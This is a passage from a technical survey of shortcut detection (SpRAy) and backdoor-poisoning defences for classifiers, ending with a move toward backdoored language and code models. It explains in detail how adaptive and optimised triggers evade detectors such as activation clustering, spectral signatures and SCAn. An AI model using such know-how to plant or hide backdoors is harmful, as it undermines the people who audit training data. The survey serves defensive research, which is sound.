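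| Task | Altered before correction | Altered after correction | Average group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background | Square | 51.1% to 94.5% |
| Smiling or serious | Copyright tag | Facial expression | 51.3% to 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Makeup | Hair colour | 72.7% to 79.1% |
| Type of follicle | Size | Inner cells | 65.9% to 83.9% |

The follicle result is the most interesting for clustering because size and cell layers overlap in a heatmap but are easy to tell apart in a pair of pictures. The two middle columns are based on a few example images, while the accuracy figures cover whole test sets. In most of these comparisons, the teacher was a model trained on data without the misleading correlation, which an analyst would rarely have.

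The results also depend heavily on the image generator. Bender and colleagues tried four. With ACE, the correction worked well for smiles, reaching 79.4%, but did nothing for the squares. With FastDiME, it worked for the squares, at 88.1%, but much less well for smiles, at 60.6%. Some generators tend to change features that cover few pixels, and others fail to find a change that flips the label. An analyst who sees only the tag change therefore can't conclude that the classifier ignores the face, because other changes might also flip the label.

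Bender and colleagues didn't generate counterfactuals for each cluster separately, but doing so for photographs from the four horse clusters would be a natural test of the horse strategies. If the program removed the tag from both portrait and landscape photographs, this would support treating them as one strategy. If it removed the hurdles in the hurdle cluster but altered the animal in the horse-and-rider cluster, this would be good reason to treat those clusters as two strategies.

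## How well do the methods work when the unusual group is small or the shortcut is subtle?

In most of the successful tests so far, the unusual group was fairly large. About a fifth of the horse photographs had the copyright tag, and Chen and colleagues got near-perfect results when they poisoned 10% to 33% of a class. Delzer and Bender made the task much harder by running SpRAy on classes of 500 images in which only ten were unusual.

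### Five datasets with a misleading feature

They used five datasets, each with two labels and one feature that misleadingly matches the label:

| Dataset | Label to predict | Misleading feature |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Dark or bright square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark in the corner |
| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Breast cancer or healthy tissue | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
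| Follicles | Growing or primordial | Size of the follicle |

The first four each have two versions with 1,000 images each. In the symmetric version, the misleading feature matches the label in 98% of each class, which leaves ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, one class splits evenly, 250 to 250, and the other splits 490 to 10. Eight of the ten exceptions are in the training set and two are in the validation set. Follicles has a natural link between size and label and is used unchanged, so its small groups have more than 100 images each.

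The networks, all of a common type called ResNet-18, learned the shortcuts. On symmetric Squares, the network classified every training image correctly, but only 1.8% of new images in the worst of the four groups. It had apparently memorised the few training images that didn't fit the shortcut. On symmetric CelebA Blond, the network classified 38.2% of new images in the worst group correctly, so it relied less on the misleading feature and there was less for SpRAy to detect.

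### How they ran SpRAy

Delzer and Bender used concept relevance propagation to compute relevance in hidden layers, then clustered it. They tried different layers, numbers of eigenvectors and ways of compressing the relevance. They ran four clustering algorithms, including k-means, and also drew clusters by hand on two-dimensional plots of the eigenvector values.

Of the clustering algorithms, only DBSCAN, which builds clusters from densely packed points, produced usable groups, and only occasionally. The final labels therefore came from clusters that people drew by hand, knowing which feature they were looking for. Delzer and Bender doubt that someone without this knowledge could have got the same results, so their figures are probably close to the best SpRAy could have done on these networks.

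The table shows how many images SpRAy put in each small group and how many of them belonged there. The last column is calculated from the reported percentages.

| Small group | True size | Size found by SpRAy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric: dark squares | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric: bright squares | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric: not smiling | 10 | 30 | 6 |
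| Smiling, symmetric: smiling | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 10 | No usable group | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric: healthy | 10 | No usable group | – |
| Camelyon17, symmetric: cancer | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Blond, both versions | 10 each | No usable group | – |
| Follicles: large primordial | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles: small growing | 114 | 145 | 92 |

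The Follicles rows are less certain, because the group sizes in the results don't match the description of the dataset.

Overall accuracy would hide most of these errors. On symmetric CelebA Smiling, SpRAy assigned 96.4% of the images to the right group, but assuming there were no exceptions would have been right for 98%.

### Why subtle features are hard to cluster

Small groups can't be the only problem, because SpRAy also failed on large ones. In asymmetric CelebA Blond, it couldn't separate 250 men from 250 women. In asymmetric Camelyon17, the healthy class has 250 images from each hospital, but SpRAy assigned only about 67% of them to the right hospital, when guessing would give 50%. In the cancer class of the same dataset, however, it found nine of the ten exceptions.

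Gender is hard to cluster because a network might recognise one man by his beard, another by his eyebrows and a third by his lack of makeup. Their heatmaps could differ from each other as much as from the heatmap of a woman. Spectral clustering can still join such a group if there are enough intermediate cases, but ten photographs are unlikely to provide them.

Clustering may find no gap between the two watermark groups in CelebA Smiling. Every photograph has the watermark, but its opacity ranges continuously from 0 to 1, and the groups meet at 0.5. A heatmap just below this limit should look almost the same as one just above it. SpRAy became known for finding a copyright tag in horse photographs, but those photographs either had the tag or didn't.

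Other features can also produce clearer clusters than the one the analyst is looking for. In Camelyon17, some images from one hospital have a black bar across part of the picture. In the symmetric version, these images happened to fall only in the healthy class, and SpRAy grouped them instead of separating the hospitals. In CelebA Blond, it often grouped photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender suspect that background colour had by chance become a second misleading feature, which SpRAy may have detected, but they had no labels to check this.

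The best layer also varied between datasets. For Squares, a layer in the middle of the network separated bright from dark backgrounds better than a late one, while the other datasets usually needed one of the last layers. Some CelebA heatmaps were easy to read but clustered badly, while some Squares heatmaps clustered well despite looking poor. Good clustering seems to depend on heatmaps being alike within a group and different between groups.

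### Why small groups lose to even splits

In one class of symmetric Squares, the ten exceptions were clearly visible on the plot, and a person could draw a line around them. K-means still split the class in the wrong place. He (2024), in *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means*, explains this tendency using the quantity that k-means maximises when it makes two clusters:

N₁ · N₂ · ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²

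Here N₁ and N₂ are the cluster sizes and μ₁ and μ₂ are the cluster averages. The product of the sizes is 4,900 for clusters of 10 and 490, and 62,500 for two clusters of 250, almost 13 times as much. The clustering therefore separates out the small group only if its distance from the rest is at least 3.6 times the distance between the two halves of an even split. Cutting a bell curve in half gives averages about 1.6 standard deviations apart, so a group of 10 would have to lie about 5.7 standard deviations from the rest, compared with 1.6 for a group of 250.

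More flexible models can make the same mistake. *ASSET* (2023), which proposes another way to detect poisoned data, notes that when few examples are poisoned, a mixture of two Gaussians tends to fit both Gaussians to the clean examples.

Spectral clustering also favors groups of similar size, even before its k-means step. It approximately minimizes the ratio cut, which is the number of links a split cuts multiplied by n/N₁ + n/N₂, where n is the number of images and N₁ and N₂ are the group sizes. This factor is about 51 for groups of 10 and 490, but 4 for an even split. *Spectral Clustering with Unbalanced Data* (Qian and Saligrama, 2013) derives the general condition. If the small group's share is y, an even split has the lower ratio cut whenever the true boundary cuts more than 4y(1 − y) times as many links as the even split does. For a share of 2%, this happens when the true boundary cuts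 more than about 8% as many links as the even split.

That limit is strict because an image in a group of ten has only nine others to link to. If the analyst links each image to its 15 nearest neighbours, every image in the group has at least six links to images outside it, so at least 60 links cross the true boundary. The clustering would then choose the true boundary over an even split only if the even split cut more than 760 links. Using fewer neighbours helps only up to a point.

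### What the labelling errors cost

Delzer and Bender also measured how much these errors matter when someone uses the groups to correct a network. They ran four correction methods, first with the true groups and then with SpRAy's:

- Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains the last layer on a small set with equally many images from each group. Here that usually meant eight per group.
- Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups with the largest errors.
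- P-ClArC is the faster version of class artifact compensation, which projects the misleading feature's direction out of the hidden activations.
- RR-ClArC retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction.

The table gives the average accuracy over the four groups. In each cell, the first number is for the true groups and the second for SpRAy's.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
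|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1% | 52.1%, 52.1% | 61.3%, 64.2% | 78.6%, 76.1% | 79.6%, 86.8% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1% | 73.9%, 68.8% | 77.1%, 76.8% | 85.2%, 76.2% | 92.4%, 90.4% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3% | 57.5%, 54.0% | 56.3%, 59.6% | 65.9%, 64.6% | 68.7%, 57.0% |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4% | 81.8%, 77.5% | 81.0%, 77.0% | 81.5%, 76.5% | 75.1%, 75.8% |
| Follicles | 72.5% | 82.7%, 76.1% | 79.2%, 73.5% | 76.6%, 78.3% | 79.8%, 68.8% |

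Using SpRAy's groups reduced the average improvement across these five datasets from 5.9 to 2.0 percentage points for DFR, from 7.3 to 6.5 for Group DRO, from 13.9 to 10.7 for P-ClArC and from 15.4 to 12.1 for RR-ClArC. The true reduction is larger, because the table leaves out the four dataset versions where SpRAy's groups were too poor to use.

Some of the differences are noise. SpRAy's groups for Squares were almost perfect, yet P-ClArC did 9 points worse with them on the asymmetric version and RR-ClArC did 7 points better on the symmetric one. Delzer and Bender attribute these differences to the validation set, which they used to choose each method's settings. With two images from a small group, its measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a bad network can easily score well by luck.

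Wrong labels make this choice even harder. On CelebA Smiling, RR-ClArC fell from 68.7% to 57.0% when it used SpRAy's groups. One of the other 20 best candidates would have done about as well as the network corrected with true groups, but the mislabelled validation images led the researchers to choose a worse one.

The correction with counterfactual images needs no group labels and averaged 85.0% on the same five datasets. However, it did not improve results on asymmetric Camelyon17, and it used a model trained on data without the misleading feature.

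### Finding a few poisoned examples

Methods that search hidden activations for backdoors also have trouble with small groups. The guarantee for spectral signatures requires rarer poison to lie farther from the clean examples, and SPECTRE eases this problem but doesn't remove it. *ASSET* reports how many poisoned images each method left among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images when the trigger was a small patch:

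| Poisoned images | Left by spectral signatures | Left by activation clustering |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 500 | 37 | 416 |
| 2,500 | 109 | 238 |
| 10,000 | 817 | 1,086 |
| 25,000 | 7,963 | 774 |

Both methods missed the largest share when there were only 25 poisoned images. But *ASSET* counts a defence as successful if 30 or fewer poisoned images remain, since more than that can still give the attack a success rate above 30%. By this standard, both methods succeeded in the first row, although spectral signatures found nothing. *BackdoorBench* (2024) tested poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10% of the dataset and found that attacks usually succeeded more often after either defence at higher rates. A defence can miss a smaller share of a large attack and still leave more poisoned images behind.

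For simple triggers, then, the groups that are hardest to find may also do the least harm, but this isn't true of every attack. With a carefully optimised trigger called Narcissus, 25 correctly labelled images were enough for a 99.7% success rate, and neither method found any of them.

Small groups also make false alarms a bigger problem. Suppose a detector finds 90% of poisoned images and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. In a class of 5,000 images with 25 poisoned, it flags about 249 clean images and 22 or 23 poisoned ones, so only about one in twelve flagged images is poisoned. If 500 of the 5,000 were poisoned, the same detector would flag 225 clean images and 450 poisoned ones, so two thirds of the flagged images would be poisoned.

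The defender also has to search the other classes. Nine more clean classes of the same size would add 2,250 false alarms, and fewer than one flagged image in 100 would be poisoned. This may be acceptable if the defender only wants to clean the data, because deleting every flagged image removes most of the poison and about 5% of the clean images. It is a much bigger problem for someone who has to look through the flagged images to decide whether there was an attack.

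The detector in this example is better than many real ones. Across seven attacks in *ASSET*, activation clustering found 48.9% of the poisoned images on average and flagged 32.0% of the clean ones. At those rates, it would flag about 1,590 clean images and 12 poisoned ones in the class of 5,000.

### Combining two detectors

If two detectors make different mistakes, combining them might help. Tamang tested this with spectral signatures and activation clustering on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10, with 0%, 1%, 5% or 10% of the dataset poisoned and five training runs for each setting. The fused score of an image is

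g = ½ŝ + ½f

where ŝ is the image's spectral rank within its class, from 0 to 1, and f is 1 if activation clustering flags the image and 0 otherwise. The clustering uses the same 35% size limit as before.

Every image that the clustering flags gets a fused score of at least 0.5, and every other image gets at most 0.5. The flagged images therefore come first, and the spectral rank only determines the order within each set.

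The table shows the clustering's recall (the share of poisoned images it found) and the AUC of each of the two scores (the chance that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one).

| Dataset | Poisoned | Spectral AUC | Clustering recall | Fused AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays | 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays | 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
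| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The fused score performs better than the spectral score in every row except the last. This doesn't show that it performs better than clustering alone, because AUC and recall measure different things.

The spectral method also did better on the X-rays than its AUC suggests. At 10% poisoning, the poisoned images made up 28% of their class, so even a perfect ranking within that class would have spread them over the top 28% of ranks. Clean images in the other class also occupied those top ranks, which limited the AUC to about 0.90, and the measured value was 0.894. Fusion probably helped mainly because the clustering flags showed which class was poisoned.

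On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, half of the target class was poisoned, which is probably why the clustering flagged nothing. Tamang does not explain why the spectral score also failed, but the even split is probably the reason for that too. When the two groups are the same size, the class average lies halfway between them. The score measures distance from that average, so clean and poisoned images get similar scores.

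Tamang also tried a stricter rule, which flags an image only if the clustering flags it and its spectral rank is in the top 10% of its class. This rule can't raise recall, the share of poisoned images that are flagged, because it only flags images that the clustering already flagged. Precision, the share of flagged images that are poisoned, can rise or fall, depending on how many of the dropped images are clean.

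In one X-ray run with 5% poison, clustering alone found all 235 poisoned images with no false alarms, so the stricter rule could not improve the result. The rule cut recall to 61.7%, because the top 10% of the target class's 1,449 images contained only 145, all of them poisoned. On clean CIFAR-10 data, the rule still raised false alarms in two of the five runs.

None of these settings includes a very small group. Even at the lowest poisoning rate, the poisoned images made up about 4% of their class in the X-rays and 9% in CIFAR-10.

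### What can an analyst conclude from finding no cluster?

Finding no suspicious cluster should make an analyst less suspicious of a classifier, but often only slightly. Delzer and Bender examined nine networks that all relied on a misleading feature to some extent, and SpRAy gave no usable groups for four of them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a classifier uses a shortcut, and that SpRAy would miss a shortcut four times out of nine. If a sound classifier never produces a suspicious cluster, finding none lowers the chance of a shortcut to about 31%. An analyst who doesn't know what to look for would probably miss more shortcuts, so the chance would stay closer to 50%.

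When used to detect backdoors, clustering can give the same result for a clean dataset and a badly poisoned one. On CIFAR-10, Tamang's activation clustering flagged nothing in most of the clean runs and nothing in the runs with 10% poison.

The analyst may also fail to recognise a useful cluster. The heatmaps that Adebayo and colleagues tested didn't reliably reveal a blurred background, but *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* found that explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown shortcuts, though people often can't see it. A computer might therefore group such heatmaps correctly even if the analyst sees nothing wrong in them.

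A negative result is stronger evidence if the analyst first checks what the method can detect. They could add a faint mark to ten images of one class, retrain the network, confirm that it uses the mark, and run the same analysis with the same settings. If the ten images don't form a cluster, finding no cluster in the original data is only weak evidence against groups of that size. If they do, the analyst can be fairly confident that the original data contain no equally large group with an equally visible mark. The check doesn't rule out smaller groups, subtler features or shortcuts that the network uses for the whole class.

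## Do the methods hold against an attacker who knows about them?

The researchers who introduced the two backdoor detectors in 2018 argued, but did not prove, that the detectors would be hard to evade. Chen and colleagues saw "no obvious way to circumvent the defense" within their threat model, though they added that this needed further work. Their main reason was that the attacker has to act before training, so the poisoned examples would need activations like those of the target class whatever network and settings the defender chose later. Chen and colleagues also doubted that poisoned examples could be disguised this way with a trigger as convenient as a sticker. Tran and colleagues called spectral signatures "a certain barrier in the design of backdoor attacks", because an undetectable attack would have to keep training from producing the signature.

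### What the detectors assume

Both detectors depend on an assumption called latent separability ("latent" here means hidden). As Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, the hidden activations of poisoned and clean examples form separate clusters in the target class, while the activations in every other class form a single cluster. A detector needs the separate clusters to find the poisoned examples and the single clusters to avoid flagging clean classes.

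The separation may occur because the trigger produces a dominant signal. A stop sign with a sticker still has all the features that make the network predict "stop", and the sticker has to outweigh them. If those features put "stop" 10 points ahead of "speed limit", the sticker must shift the balance by more than 10 points, which takes a strong activation that real speed limit signs don't have.

The other explanation is that the network learns a separate rule for triggered inputs, because recognising a sticker has little to do with recognising road signs. Training doesn't reward the network for giving similar activations to examples that it labels by different rules.

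Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, found evidence that fits both explanations. They tested networks with ordinary backdoors, trained on German traffic signs, using random images that belonged to no class but carried the trigger. The networks gave at least 98.7% of these images the target label, so the trigger was enough on its own. This is hard to reconcile with the suggestion by Chen and colleagues that poisoned examples stand out because they resemble their source class. The balance between the two influences may differ between networks.

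Neither explanation shows that the separation is unavoidable. The output layer gives a poisoned example the attacker's label whenever its activations score higher for the target class than for any other. Clean examples of the target class meet the same condition, and both groups can meet it without being far apart. Qi and colleagues found counter-examples in which altering only the training data suppressed the separation while the backdoor still worked.

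### How far detection falls

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it will face. Two benchmarks compare the detectors on ordinary and adaptive attacks. The earlier one, by the same group, is in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022). The newer one, in *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), uses versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class is 2 or 100 times as large as each of the others.

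The table shows their results, averaged over the attacks of each type. "Found" is the share of poisoned images flagged, and "false" is the share of clean images flagged. The averages for Lin and colleagues leave out Narcissus, the optimised trigger that both methods had missed in other tests.

| Test | Attacks | Spectral signatures: found | False | Activation clustering: found | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
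| Qi and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8 ordinary | 77% | 16% | 57% | 4% |
| | 3 adaptive | 26% | 4% | 0% | 4% |
| Qi and colleagues, traffic signs | 6 ordinary | 83% | 39% | 76% | 7% |
| | 3 adaptive | 69% | 23% | 33% | 7% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2 to 1 | 7 ordinary | 56% | 7% | 46% | 19% |
| | 2 adaptive | 14% | 3% | 21% | 15% |
| Lin and colleagues, 100 to 1 | 7 ordinary | 30% | 9% | 19% | 3% |
| | 2 adaptive | 14% | 4% | 8% | 2% |

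In every test, both methods found fewer poisoned images when the attack was adaptive. Activation clustering found none in five of the six adaptive tests by Qi and colleagues. In the sixth, on traffic signs, it found 99.5% of them, so an attack designed to evade a detector doesn't always succeed.

The false alarms make some of these figures look better than they are. Deleting 15% of the images at random would remove about 15% of the poisoned ones, so the 21% that activation clustering found in the 2-to-1 test is little better than chance. In one adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures flagged 4.5% of the clean images but only 1.1% of the poisoned ones. The poisoned images must have been less extreme than typical clean ones along the direction the method uses.

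The defences can also fail for reasons other than the attacker knowing about them. Qi and colleagues tried to use the lowest poisoning rate at which each attack still worked, and activation clustering found nothing even in three of the eight ordinary attacks on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues report that existing defences get worse as the classes become more unequal in size, so their figures mix the effects of imbalance and attack. The fairest comparison is probably between one ordinary attack and its adaptive version, which Qi and colleagues plotted at the same poisoning rate of 0.3%. On CIFAR-10, spectral signatures found 91.8% of the poisoned images in the ordinary version and 51.6% in the adaptive one, while activation clustering found 65.6% and 0%. These are averages of three runs that varied a lot.

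SPECTRE, which whitens the activations before scoring them, performed much better on CIFAR-10. It found between 77.8% and 100% of the poisoned images in the three adaptive attacks, and retraining without the flagged images reduced every attack's success rate to below 4%. But on the traffic signs, it found none of the poisoned images in any of the three attacks.

The separation also depends on the network. Qi and colleagues plotted the activations of two networks trained on data from the same adaptive attack. The poisoned images were much more separate in a standard network with 11.2 million weights than in a small one with 270,000. Since the defender chooses the network, this gives some support to Chen and colleagues' argument that an attacker can't prepare for every choice.

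Neither benchmark includes SpRAy, but Qi and colleagues tested SentiNet, a detector that looks for small regions that dominate a prediction's heatmap. It found at least 94% of the poisoned images in one adaptive attack on both datasets, but less than 2% in another. It also found only 2.2% in the ordinary version of that second attack on CIFAR-10. SentiNet therefore probably missed the second attack because the trigger has no small region to highlight, rather than because the attacker knew about the defence.

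### Testing for one group or two

Tang and colleagues had already found that an adaptive attack could evade activation clustering, and designed a stricter test in response. Their method, the statistical contamination analyzer (SCAn), uses information from all the classes to test whether the activations of a given class fit one group or two better.

SCAn treats the activation vector r of an example as the sum of two parts:

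r = μ + e

The first part, μ, is the same for every example of a class. The second, e, is variation such as lighting or pose. SCAn assumes this variation follows the same normal distribution in every class, with covariance matrix S. A poisoned class then contains two groups with different centres but the same S.

The defender first estimates S from a set of clean examples. For each class, SCAn randomly splits the examples into two groups, computes each group's centre, moves each example to the group with the closer centre, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It measures distance relative to S, so a difference counts for less in a direction where examples naturally vary a lot. This is almost the same as running k-means with k = 2 on whitened activations.

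The test statistic J measures how much closer the examples are to their centres when there are two centres instead of one:

J = Σ (r − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − m) − Σ (r − mⱼ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (r − mⱼ)

Here m is the centre of the whole class and mⱼ is the centre of the example's own group. Two centres always fit at least as well as one, so J is large even for clean classes. SCAn therefore flags a class only if its J is more than about 7.4 standard deviations from the median J across classes. It estimates the standard deviation in a way that a few poisoned classes can't distort much.

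In tests by Tang and colleagues, SCAn was far better than activation clustering against the adaptive attack. With both methods set to detect 95% of poisoned classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes for traffic signs, while activation clustering flagged 77.5%. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 0% and 21.1%. Neither method gave any false alarms with ordinary attacks.

Tang and colleagues also ran an automated search for a trigger that would lower SCAn's score, but it had made no progress after a month and 10,000 attempts. When Qi and colleagues later benchmarked SCAn on CIFAR-10, it found an average of 96% of the poisoned images in ordinary attacks but none in the three adaptive attacks, one of which SCAn was designed to detect.

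Smaller poisoned groups may be part of the reason, because SCAn shares the preference of k-means for even splits. If a share p of a class is poisoned and the two centres are D apart, measured relative to S, then splitting the class correctly gives

J = n · p(1 − p) · D²

where n is the size of the class. Suppose n is 5,000 and D is 4. With 5% of the class poisoned, the correct split gives a J of 3,800, while cutting a bell curve in half gives about 3,180. With 3% poisoned, the correct split gives only about 2,330, so cutting the clean examples in half fits better and SCAn loses the poisoned group. Tang and colleagues had used 1,000 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, or 2% of the dataset. A rate of 0.3% is only 150 images, about 3% of the target class.

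Unlike the original detectors, SCAn needs clean data, because poisoned examples could distort the estimate of S. Tang and colleagues used a clean set one tenth the size of the dataset in their first tests and 1,000 clean images in the comparison with activation clustering, but 0.3% of the dataset was enough when the attacker targeted a single class. SCAn still worked when 17% of that set was poisoned. It needed more clean data when an attacker targeted many classes at once. With 1%, it began to miss classes once there were eight targets, while 18% was enough for 21 of the 43 traffic sign classes. If more than half the classes are targets, the median class is itself poisoned and the comparison no longer works, although such an attack also noticeably lowers the network's accuracy.

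### Changing the training instead of the detector

Activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and SCAn all train a network in the usual way and then look for traces of the attack. Qi and colleagues argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, control over everything that happens after the attacker supplies the data. They propose training a network solely to reveal the poisoned examples.

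A defense called confusion training mixes the suspect data with clean images that get new, wrong labels at every step. These labels make it hard for the network to learn what ordinary cars or birds look like. But the clean images contain no trigger, so the network can still learn to associate the trigger with the target class. At the end, the defender flags the training images for which the network still predicts the dataset's label.

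With 2,000 clean images, confusion training found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every adaptive attack on both datasets, and flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. With 250 clean images, the false alarm rate rose as high as 21.4% on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues later got much weaker results. In their 2-to-1 test, the method found 68.7% and 77.2% of the poisoned images in the two adaptive attacks, and in their 100-to-1 test it found 0% and 9.3%.

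Lin and colleagues propose judging each image separately, so that the size of its class matters less. Their detector, RPP, adds random noise to an image and measures how much the network's output probabilities change. A trigger usually keeps the prediction stable, so RPP flags images whose probabilities change unusually little. It sets the cut-off using 100 clean images. In the 2-to-1 test, RPP found 87.4% and 86.7% of the poisoned images in the adaptive attacks, with false alarm rates of 4.9% and 11.2%.

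Those attacks were designed to evade methods based on latent separability, so Lin and colleagues also tested two attacks aimed at RPP itself. Against one of them, RPP found 90.0% of the poisoned images when the classes were equal in size and 59.7% when one class was 200 times as large as the others. They describe these as tests of representative strategies and don't claim that RPP resists every strategy.

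*TED-LaST* (2025), another defence built for adaptive attacks, treats a false alarm rate of 5% as acceptable in practice. On CIFAR-10, that rate would produce about 2,500 false alarms in a search for 150 poisoned images.

### Why a trigger can look like any other feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that better detectors can't solve the whole problem. They see a trigger as a feature of the data, which can't be distinguished from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack.

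They illustrate this with a version of ImageNet in which some cats wear hats. The pictures are plausible and the labels are right, but a network trained on them tends to answer "cat" when somebody adds a hat to another picture. An attacker could have added the hats, or people could have happened to photograph cats in hats, and the files could be identical in both cases. A detector that sees only the files must then give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them.

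Some features work as triggers without any change to the dataset. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every defence must make an assumption, and that each assumption can fail in its own way. Defences that assume latent separability fail if the hidden activations of poisoned examples aren't separate from those of clean ones. Defences that assume a small trigger fail if the trigger is large. Others assume that learning from poisoned examples doesn't help the network classify clean ones, which is false for some attacks that keep the correct labels.

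Detection can still work in practice despite this argument. A yellow square that appears only on mislabelled stop signs is easy to recognise as an attack because we know what road signs look like and what their labels should be. That knowledge comes from outside the dataset, and using it also means making assumptions.

### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. To define strength, they consider networks trained on random parts of the data. Let g(k) be the average output for pictures with a certain feature when exactly k training pictures have that feature and the picture being tested isn't among them. The output measures how strongly the network favours the label that the dataset gives the picture. The strength of the feature is the effect of one more example:

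s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A successful backdoor must be strong for some k, because the output for triggered pictures is low when no training pictures have the trigger and high when all the poisoned ones are included. If another feature with as many examples were stronger, it would make a better trigger, so there would be no reason to flag the weaker one first. This is a sound way to rank features, but a trigger could still do harm without being the strongest feature.

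Measuring strength directly requires knowing the feature, which is what the defender is trying to find. Khaddaj and colleagues avoid this with datamodels, which predict a network's output from the list of pictures it was trained on. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. For each picture, they fitted one weight per training picture, so that the weights of the pictures in a training set add up to approximately the network's output on that picture.

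The strength of any group of pictures can be estimated from these weights. Each member's score is the average weight of the group's members minus the average weight of all the other pictures, and the group's strength is the average of these scores. Poisoned pictures should score highly because the network learns the same association from all of them, so each one raises the output for the others. The method therefore groups pictures by how they affect each other in training, regardless of where their activations lie.

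Checking every possible group would take far too long, so the search starts with a random group and swaps members for non-members as long as this raises the score. It repeats this from 1,000 random starts for each of several group sizes. The defender then deletes the pictures that most often end up in the final groups, usually 10% of the dataset, and trains a new network.

Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks. The first four in the table mislabel the poisoned pictures, and the last four keep their correct labels. The figures are the network's accuracy on test pictures with the trigger. This accuracy should be about 86% if the backdoor is gone.

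| Share of dataset poisoned | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 19.9% | 19.7% | 31.0% | 85.1% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 13.6% | 83.1% |
| 1.5% | 49.6% | 48.9% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 10.7% | 10.8% | 13.3% | 83.7% |
| 1.5% | 75.6% | 82.8% | 85.4% | 83.7% |
| 5% | 41.9% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 84.8% |
| 5% | 71.7% | 73.3% | 82.7% | 84.0% |
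| 10% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 71.9% | 84.7% |

The new method was the most consistent, since accuracy never fell below 83%. But inverse self-paced learning, another defence, did slightly better in the first six rows, and spectral signatures did so in two. The new method also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. None of the eight attacks was designed to evade it.

The second row also shows how the assumption can fail. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, a random half of the data still contains about 1,250 poisoned pictures. The network had already learned the trigger from these, so adding one more made no difference and the measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths therefore separated poisoned from clean pictures poorly, with an AUC of 0.61. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained the networks on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. A defender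 wouldn't know in advance which fraction to use, and trying several would mean training many thousands of networks for each one.

### What this means for artefacts

An artefact can change a label in the same way as a trigger, even though no attacker planted it, as the copyright tag did on the picture of the sports car. Someone looking for artefacts wants to find every feature that the classifier shouldn't use, whether or not it was planted, so the argument by Khaddaj and colleagues is less of an obstacle for them.

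The data alone doesn't show which features are legitimate evidence for a class. Adding antlers or the copyright tag to a picture can change its label, but only the antlers are a good reason to answer "deer". *EX-RAY* (2021) calls such features natural backdoors and describes telling them apart from planted ones as an open problem. In one example from a clean ImageNet model, a trigger for "junco", a small bird, showed the bird's eyes and beak. Because natural backdoors are common, a search for backdoors can raise many false alarms, and deleting the pictures that contain them would remove some of the best evidence for the class.

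The results for adaptive attacks don't show how well clustering finds artefacts, because nobody adjusts an artefact to escape detection. But images with artefacts are less likely than images with ordinary backdoor triggers to separate from clean images in the hidden activations, because an artefact such as the tag in a horse photograph doesn't have to outweigh evidence for another label. This may be why spectral signatures could hardly detect the patch on correctly labelled aeroplanes in the experiment by Anders and colleagues.

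Clean classes can also have more than one group for harmless reasons. Tang and colleagues found that, in a collection of face photographs, the classes for people with both baby and adult pictures got higher SCAn scores than other clean classes, although still well below the poisoned ones. SCAn had detected the difference in age.

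## Do the methods carry over to language and code models?

When Chen and colleagues found the poisoned film reviews in 2018, they could sort the reviews by label because their classifier had only two possible answers. A model that answers questions or describes program code writes free text. An attacker can still teach it to give a chosen response to a trigger, but the defender needs new ways to measure each example and choose which ones to compare.

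### One vector for each text

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer computes an activation vector for every token. A text of 200 tokens has 200 vectors in each layer, so we can't compare it directly with a text of 50 tokens. Averaging the vectors solves this, but it can dilute the effect of a trigger word. If the word shifts its own token's activations by 20 and doesn't change the others, the average shifts by 2 in a text of 10 tokens and by 0.1 in a text of 200. Real layers pass information between tokens, so the dilution is usually less severe.

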